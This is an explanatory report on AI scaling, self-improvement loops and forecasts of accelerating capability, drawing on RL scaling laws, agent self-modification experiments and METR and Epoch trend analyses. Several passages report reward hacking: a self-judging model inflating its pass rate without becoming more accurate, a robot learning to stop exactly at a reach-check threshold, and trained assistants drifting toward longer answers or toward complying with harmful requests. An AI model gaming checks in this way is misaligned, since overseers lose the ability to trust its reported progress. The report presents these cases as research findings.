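*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports how nineteen models scored on a test that required several steps of reasoning in Korean. Scores stayed near zero for models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply. The researchers also scored each step separately and fitted a straight line to the weaker models' results. The line predicted the five strongest models' scores on every step except the last, which was simple division. The weaker models had probably accumulated small errors in the earlier steps and so reached the division with the wrong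 numbers.

The scoring rule doesn't explain every sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and scored them by the probability they gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. Performance on two large exams still began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found another cause, random variation between training runs, in models that learned addition and then had to add longer numbers. Runs that differed only in their random starting conditions split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. With one run at each model size, a chance switch from the bad group to the good one looks like a sudden ability, and a different set of random starts can give a smooth curve.

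Schaeffer's explanation is convincing for many tasks that require an exact answer, but weaker for multiple-choice exams. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some real jumps might exist. Finer scoring gives forecasters more warning. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), one large project scored models by the probabilities they gave to answers, and found that runs with 0.01% of the target compute made results on five well-known tests over 80% predictable.

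An emergent ability is limited evidence for runaway growth, because a jump in a score at some level of compute doesn't mean that research is getting faster, and the score levels off again afterwards. Such jumps do mean that scores on a pass-or-fail test of whether AI can do a researcher's job could stay near zero until shortly before AI can do it.

### Reinforcement learning

A model first learns to predict text and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. This second stage produces much of the skill at mathematics, coding and long tasks that distinguishes recent systems from earlier ones.

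Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large study of how its results depend on compute. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour. The models trained on mathematics problems, and the researchers set aside 1,000 of the problems for testing. Instead of a power law, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

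R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is that share at the start, and A is its ceiling. C is compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for the best method tested, so a model has made 20% of its possible gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

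In their main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the prediction. A larger model also followed its curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Each forecast covers less than a threefold increase in compute, and both predict performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose, but they leave open how well such training carries over to different work.

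The performance ceiling depends on the combination of model, data and method, and researchers can raise it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, with a margin of error of about two points. Larger batches of problems and longer answers raised it too. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings and did worse in long ones, so a laboratory or an automated research system that judged methods only by short runs would sometimes choose the wrong one.

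Researchers often can't tell whether a training run is approaching a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the levelling off usually appears only late, beyond most researchers' budgets. Several groups therefore use a simpler law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. This law and one with a ceiling both fitted the measured range almost perfectly. Predictions up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics and less so in coding and planning. The simpler law must eventually fail, since no score can pass 100%, but early data don't show where.

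Reinforcement learning also gave developers a way to improve models rapidly, because they had previously devoted so little compute to it. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute used for the model's initial training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two successive models, o1 and o3. At tenfold per model, a developer starting from DeepSeek's ratio would use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for initial training in fewer than two generations, after a 27-fold increase. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget, it can't keep growing faster than the whole budget. Some of the recent speed-up in AI progress may therefore be a one-time gain from moving compute to a neglected stage of training.

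### Computation spent on each answer

A trained model can also use more computation on each question by writing a longer chain of reasoning or making many attempts. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, raising the limit on a model's output from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed training at first but raised the ceiling on its performance.

Krajewski and colleagues tested how repeated attempts affect success on programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would solve 65% of the problems and 44 would solve 99%. Real gains are usually slower because some problems are much harder than others, and extra attempts on problems already solved add nothing. In the experiment, the negative logarithm of the share of problems solved fell as a power law in the number of attempts. The researchers fitted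 their formula to the models trained with less compute, using up to 32 attempts, and it predicted the remaining results to within about three percentage points on average.

The curve was also steeper for models with more training, so they gained more from each extra attempt. However, the user pays for the extra attempts every time, whereas the developer pays for training once. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise a correct attempt. Programming problems come with tests that can do this automatically, but many research questions don't. Where such a check exists, the successful attempts can become training examples for the next model.

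## Experiments in which AI systems improve themselves

When a model's successful attempts become training examples for the next model, the process forms a loop. Researchers have built many such loops. Some retrain a model, and others rewrite the software around it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 114 of these experiments and sorted the claims that their authors make. Three possible outcomes matter most for forecasts of runaway growth:

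- The system gets better. Its final version beats its first version on tasks that played no part in choosing it.
- The improver gets better. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. A later improver is better than an earlier one if it produces a larger gain from the same starting system with the same budget.
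- Improvement speeds up. Each improver builds a better one, and the gains grow from round to round.

An improver that never changes can produce better systems for many rounds, and many useful loops work this way. If the improver also gets better, p in the growth equation is above 0, but a singularity requires p above 1.

### Self-play in board games

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for two-player board games, learns without any human examples. Its loop has four steps:

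1. A neural network looks at the board, suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search program follows the most promising moves several turns ahead and chooses a better move than the network would alone.
3. The combined program plays games against itself.
4. Training on those games improves the network, which then guides a stronger search.

The rules, the search method and the training method stay fixed.

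In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Every training run followed an S-shaped curve from random play to a plateau. For the best networks at each level of compute, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, until the networks reached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar curves for Connect Four and Pentago.

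On a computer of constant speed, each further 500 Elo points therefore takes ten times the total running time. If strength is measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent instead of by Elo, it rises as compute to the power 1.25. This corresponds to a p of about 0.2, so even this very successful loop was far from the threshold for a singularity.

A program that learns a game by playing itself has unlimited practice, because it can always play another game against an opponent of exactly its own strength. The rules also determine who won, so the feedback is fully reliable. In April 2025 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that the systems furthest beyond human ability trained in environments that consisted entirely of the game. He wrote that AI research is not a closed system with simple forms of verification. Research also has no known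 equivalent of perfect play, so a system that improves itself through research might have much more room to improve, but its feedback is slower and less reliable.

### Language models that learn from their own outputs

A language model can write unlimited text, but the text contains nothing new for it to learn unless something checks it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a model trained to match its own outputs exactly can at best stay the same. In practice it can get worse, because a finite sample of its text leaves out some rare words and facts. The next model is then trained without them, and the losses accumulate. Chen and colleagues cite several experiments in which repeated training on generated data narrowed the range of outputs or reduced performance.

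Fresh outside data can prevent this, even in shrinking amounts. Suppose each model exactly reproduces a mixture of its predecessor's text and original human text. If the human share is a half in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, the original error eventually disappears. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, about half of the error remains permanently. The outcome depends on the total influence of the outside data across all rounds, so a small share in any one round doesn't necessarily stop the error from disappearing.

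Successful self-training loops also use a checker to discard wrong answers before the model trains on the rest. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and degrades where it can't.

Results over several rounds vary widely. In *ToolACE-DEV* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model generated its own examples of how to use software tools, working through 10,000 queries in each round. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model learned competition mathematics from a teacher that had extra information and improved along with the model. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) trained models on household tasks, science tasks and search questions. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, a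 system that repeatedly revised its training data for reading electrocardiograms.

| Experiment | Length | Result | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolACE-DEV* | 3 rounds | Scores rose every round | Gains shrank |
| *On-Policy Distillation* | 50 training steps | 21.4%, 25.9%, 42.6% and 66.4% after 0, 10, 20 and 30 steps, then 65.2% after 50 | Gains grew, then stopped |
| *Privileged Retrospective Distillation* | 10 rounds | Two kinds of task improved unevenly, and search questions hardly changed | Mixed |
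| ECG-RSI | 3 rounds | Gains of 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on outside tests | Gains shrank |

The mathematics experiment shows that a short acceleration can mislead. The score rose by 4.5, 16.7 and 23.8 points over the first three intervals of ten steps. Another gain of 23.8 points would have brought it to 90% by step 40, but at step 50 it was slightly lower than at step 30. The average answer also became more than four times as long over the first 30 steps, so the better answers took more computation.

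Feedback from a faulty judge can make a self-improvement loop appear to improve when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues report an experiment in which a model judged its own answers while training against itself. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges built on other companies' models also accepted many of the wrong answers, so adding a second AI judge would not have solved the problem.

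A test that doesn't rely on AI can fail in the same way. In a robotics experiment from the same review, a system kept new skills only if they passed several checks. One check counted a reach as successful if the robot's hand came within a certain distance of its target, and the system learned to stop exactly at that distance. The robot never completed its main task in 123 rounds.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

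Retraining a model is expensive, so many researchers instead let an AI agent rewrite its harness, the code that controls the tools, memory and instructions of the model inside it. The best-known system of this kind comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests:

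1. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which initially contains one simple agent.
2. It selects a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
3. The parent examines records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
4. The new agent takes a programming test, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

New agents joined the archive, but the language model, the procedure for maintaining the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Gains on SWE-bench averaged under 0.4 percentage points a round but were uneven, and scores dropped twice along the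 line of agents that led to the best one. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop with the original agent writing every modification. Gains in that run tapered off quickly, while the full system continued to improve. Letting the agent that writes the modifications change therefore helped over the whole run. However, the two runs soon contained different agents, so the comparison doesn't test whether a later agent would modify the same code better than the original one would.

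Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to AI research in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that improves other software, such as the code that trains a model. An outer agent proposes a rewrite, and the rewritten agent works on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget. The system keeps the rewrite if the rewritten agent scores higher on hidden data than every earlier version. The models inside both agents stayed fixed, and so did the outer agent, which human engineers had designed.

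In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The first two successful rewrites came within six attempts, and the other five took 79 more, so improvements did not arrive faster as the agent got better.

AIDE² accepted seven proposals in its main run and two and four in two further runs, an average of 4.3, which luck could explain. Chen and colleagues calculate that if 99 proposals are all exactly as good as the original and their scores differ only by random error, a loop that keeps every new record will still accept 4.2 of them on average. Four tests that had no influence on the selection provide stronger evidence of improvement. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four and matched or beat the human-designed agent, although the version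 from attempt 47 did better than the final one on two.

Other loops quickly reached a plateau. *Recursa* (2026) reports a system that learned reusable components for the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The system fully solved 30% of 100 held-out tasks at the start and 31% after a preliminary stage. After each of five rounds of learning, it solved 46%, 54%, 42%, 49% and 46%. A score on 100 tasks has a random error of about five points, so only the jump from 31% to 46% is clear. *Sports Agent* (2026) tested 30 successive versions of a program that answers questions about sports data. The score rose from 78.2 to a peak of 89.5 at version 19 and was 89.0 at version 30.

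Such plateaus can occur when a loop accepts a harmful change that happens to score well. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) attributes this error to noisy tests or to reusing the same questions so often that changes start to fit those questions in particular. Later versions then build on the mistake. Gains on the loop's own test can also greatly exaggerate the real improvement. Chen and colleagues report that a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 42.4 points on the 60 tasks it used for selection, but only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two outside tests.

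### AlphaEvolve and its own models

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, has improved the training of those models. Gemini generates changes to a program, automatic evaluators run and score the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. The evaluators and the selection procedure are fixed in advance.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent made one heavily used calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The agent took days to do work that had taken experts weeks. It also found a better way of assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

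These savings complete a self-improvement loop, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and reduces Gemini's training time. But the gain from one pass through the loop was small. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1%, and they would probably get harder to find. The result also doesn't show that the next Gemini was better at finding improvements.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. In two days, the agent found better rules for managing stored data, a task that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it shows that AlphaEvolve is used more widely, but not whether its effect on its own models has grown.

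### Tests of the improver

Scores from successive rounds aren't enough to tell whether an improver is getting better, because the system it works on changes too. An improver may become more skilled while its gains shrink, because a system that already scores 90% has little left to gain. An improver that hasn't changed can also make larger gains in a later round if the system has become easier to improve. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend giving an earlier and a later improver copies of the same system and the same budget. Of 26 studies that claimed their improver had become better, only four did this.

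The largest of these systems is *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which revises its training data, its harness and its model. Researchers made two copies of one released system. The original improver raised the first copy's score by 4.9 points, and an improver that the system had updated raised the second copy's by 7.2. This is good evidence that one update made the improver better, and it comes from a loop that also changes the model. The overall advantage over the strongest fixed method was 3.6 points.

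The MetaRSI report concludes that self-improvement loops are limited by what they can verify and that "no loop creates capability", so anything genuinely new has to come from outside the loop. Evidence from MetaRSI can't establish such a general rule, and the rule is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero, which reached perfect play in Hex with only the rules and a referee. The report's practical point that a loop needs a reliable source of correction is sounder.

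In an earlier system, STOP, the self-improved improver did better than the original with the language model GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. In MASS, another of the four studies, AI judges recorded gains, but two tests that checked answers by running code showed none.

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test on AIDE². They replaced the human-designed outer agent with the version from attempt 47 and compared the two in three runs of 50 steps each. Both started from the same agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the self-improved version and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The self-improved version reached its final range in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-designed one, but the researchers consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion and say that running enough would be prohibitively expensive.

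Showing that improvement speeds up would require this kind of comparison over several generations, with the advantage growing each time. Two studies in the review came closest. Each applied improvers from successive rounds to the same starting system, and the later improvers did better. Neither reported equal budgets, however, and improvers can keep getting better while the gain from each round shrinks. The experiments therefore provide many examples of better systems and a few of better improvers, but no convincing example of sustained acceleration.

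### Small loops and whole laboratories

Defenders of the explosion argument can reply that most of these loops don't improve the underlying model, which is the most important part of the system. A coding agent with a frozen model can only use that model's existing abilities more effectively, so its progress should plateau. A laboratory can also change the training data, the training method and the model itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave retraining the underlying model to future work because it requires so much computation.

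Some of the results support this reply. Zhang and colleagues took the best harness their system had found and ran it with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the same model in the original harness. The improved harness therefore added about 40 points with the newer model, compared with 30 points with the model used to develop it. Better models and better harnesses can thus reinforce each other, and an experiment that freezes the model misses that effect. The results from STOP also suggest that a loop may fail with one generation of models and work with the next, so failures of older systems are weak evidence about current ones.

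The reply is less convincing for the self-training experiments, which did change the model and often still plateaued. But those experiments adjusted an existing model on a narrow set of tasks, rather than redesigning one and training it from scratch.

Larger loops have their own difficulties. A coding agent can test a change to its harness on a few dozen tasks, but *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes that measuring one proposal for developing a language model takes a full training run. This lengthens the generation time and limits how many ideas a laboratory can try. A larger system can also learn to satisfy a faulty judge, and discovering the mistake takes more resources. The frozen-model objection is a good reason not to treat these plateaus as proof that laboratories will reach a plateau, but it isn't evidence that they won't.

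*RSI Arena* (October 2026) comes closer to the laboratory's task. It gave ten leading models the same 30-billion-parameter base model, which had not been trained for conversation, and allowed each 1,000 GPU-hours and six days to turn it into a useful assistant. The models chose the data, wrote the training programs and selected the final versions. All ten succeeded. The best assistant, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and the finished version made by the base model's developer, across 12 tests.

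In a second stage, the models received three more days and the votes of people who had compared the assistants. Gains on the tests were modest, some models trained their assistants to give longer answers, and one assistant became more willing to comply with harmful requests. The new assistants did not train others, so the experiment did not complete a cycle of self-improvement. But every model had the same starting point and budget, which a fair comparison of their ability to train assistants requires. A laboratory could repeat the experiment with each new generation of its models to measure how much better they are at training a successor.

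## How fast capability has grown over time, and which curve fits

Researchers have given successive AI models the same tests for much longer than they have run self-improvement experiments. If AI were speeding up its own development, the capability trend should bend upward. But a bend can have other causes, and whether one appears depends partly on how researchers turn the test results into a single number.

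### The time horizon

METR's measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete:

1. Skilled programmers attempt each task in a set of software tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
2. A model attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
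3. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success, p, to the task's length, t.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α is higher for models that do better overall, and β is the amount by which each doubling of length lowers the log-odds. When p is ½, the left-hand side is zero, so the logarithm of the horizon is α/β.

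In METR's first results for GPT-5, posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve of success rate against task length, which gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Unlike most research, the tasks are self-contained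 and a program can mark them.

The human times are also rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR typically has about four attempts per task to average and relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon has a unit that anyone can understand, but it covers only one set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, whose unit has no everyday meaning. It uses item response theory, a method that lets examiners compare candidates who answered different questions. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built in this way and scaled to match the ECI:

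P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all of these together from the table of results. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises its chance to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%.

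The results don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. As with Elo ratings, equal increases in score multiply the odds of success by equal factors. Linear growth in the ECI is therefore best compared with exponential growth in the time horizon, which is linear on a logarithmic scale.

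### METR's trend and the limits of its tasks

The original time horizon study, published in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates after METR expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Models included | Original doubling time | Revised doubling time | Growth per year at revised rate |
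|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time is shorter for more recent periods, which is consistent with acceleration, but the choice of tasks accounts for some of the change. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and that alone made the trend line steeper. The period since 2024 also contains few record-setting models. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked at the older data in August 2025 and saw a much gentler change, with the doubling time falling from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

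The next table gives the revised horizons of some leading models. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026, after METR had corrected an error in its calculations. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
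| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because the model solved almost every task in the set, which shows that its horizon is long but not how long. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks in the revised set, so METR estimated the human times for the others. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

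Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about half of the 24 hours. She doesn't take that result literally, but concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis but treated the human task times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent bias in the choice of people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with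 task length does. One likely cause of such an error, which ErnestScribbler could not test for, is that METR may have had stronger programmers for the harder tasks. The horizons also depend on modelling assumptions. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowers 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

In November 2026 METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that called for judgement.

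### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most careful attempt so far to find out whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | Formula for the score at time t |
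|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | a straight line that may change slope once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The study fits its curves to the logarithm of the horizon, so each curve is steeper in hours than it looks. A straight line on the log scale means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential means double-exponential growth. The quadratic resembles Ord's example of a growth rate that climbs steadily without ever producing a singularity. Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, so finding that progress is faster than a straight line does not show that it is heading for a singularity.

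A curve with more adjustable constants will usually fit past data better, whether or not it is right. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on the later part, then added one more result to the early part and repeated this. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main criterion was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also removed results one at a time, or in blocks, to see whether the choice of most accurate curve depended on them, and repeated the whole analysis with four ways of choosing which models to include.

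Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. At that rate, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 2.3 to 3.5 months. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well.

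WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and where companies have concentrated their training. Progress on other work may have sped up less, or not at all.

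The two-line result modestly supports the runaway forecast because it shows that progress got faster, which some critics had doubted. But the change coincided with a new way of training models and with more computation per answer, which are enough to explain it without AI speeding up AI research. A feedback loop should keep making the trend steeper after the change, but the second line is straight. METR's data from inside Anthropic bear more directly on whether AI assistance has contributed since. The two-line curve also does little to predict the next change of pace, because nobody forecasting in early 2024, before reasoning models existed, could have drawn the line for them.

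### An S-curve through METR's data

Two months earlier, Ge, Bastani and Bastani had used METR's data to reach almost the opposite conclusion. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that had set records up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and dated its inflection point to 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes, so each curve fits better on the measure used to produce it. When errors are measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 20% error on a horizon of 173 minutes adds about 1,900 times as much to the total as a 20% error on a horizon of four minutes. The S-curve therefore mainly described models released over about a year, and it was tested on the same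 data that produced it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both the unequal comparison and the lack of later data.

METR rejected S-curves for a different reason. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so until growth visibly slows, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Later results are strong evidence against this particular S-curve. A curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best models around June 2025 had horizons of 94 to 109 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the ceiling should have been a little over three hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is 5.3 hours. The revised tasks explain part of the gap, but if they raised the ceiling by as much as they raised GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling would still be only about five hours.

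Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning. Growth in each slows in turn, but their product can look exponential while one takes over from the other. In their fit, basic abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would do so in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then levels off unless there is another breakthrough. METR's finding in November 2026 that some capabilities were still growing exponentially is evidence against the predicted timing. It doesn't rule out the general idea, because a series of separate breakthroughs would look much like steady exponential growth, and another breakthrough isn't guaranteed.

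### Hyperbolas and their dates

Anyone who fits a hyperbola gets a date for the singularity, whether or not the data contain one. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from February 2026, shows how this happens. Its author fitted the same formula to five series:

y = k/(t_s − t) + c

The curve becomes infinite at the date t_s. The series were scores on the MMLU exam, the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by GitHub Copilot, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour on the preprint server arXiv.

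When the author fitted all five series together, the best-fitting date for the singularity was always the latest one the program was allowed to try. A hyperbola is nearly a straight line when its singularity is very far away, so data that follow a straight line fit better the later the date is. The author then looked for individual series that fitted best at a particular date and found only the count of papers, which gave a Tuesday in 2034. Removing any other series or correcting three wrong MMLU scores left that date unchanged.

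The author jokingly concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them was accelerating. The claim about excitement has better support than the claim about machines. MMLU scores can't exceed 100% and were already close to it, the Copilot series had only two points, and the fit used the logarithms of prices, so none of these measures could have shown a singularity in capability. The useful lesson is to check whether the fit gets worse when the predicted date moves later, because a hyperbolic forecast means little if it doesn't.

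The time horizon looks more promising for such a forecast because it has no upper limit. METR compared a hyperbola with an exponential in its original study and found the exponential a much better fit for models up to March 2025. In *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a forum post, hyperbolas with five different exponents gave these dates:

| Exponent | Singularity |
|---|---|
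| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The first three dates have passed, and the horizon has not become infinite. The others remain possible, but the predicted date shifts by more than two years depending on a constant whose value nobody knows, so it is a weak forecast.

### AI 2027's superexponential horizon

The best-known forecast with an accelerating horizon accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. If the first doubling of the horizon in the forecast's superexponential version takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

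| Months | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times | 10 times |
| 24 | 64 times | 415 times |
| 36 | 512 times | 3.8 million times |
| 40 | 1,024 times | infinite |

The two curves differ by about 30% after a year, which is far less than the uncertainty in any single horizon, but after three years they give very different forecasts.

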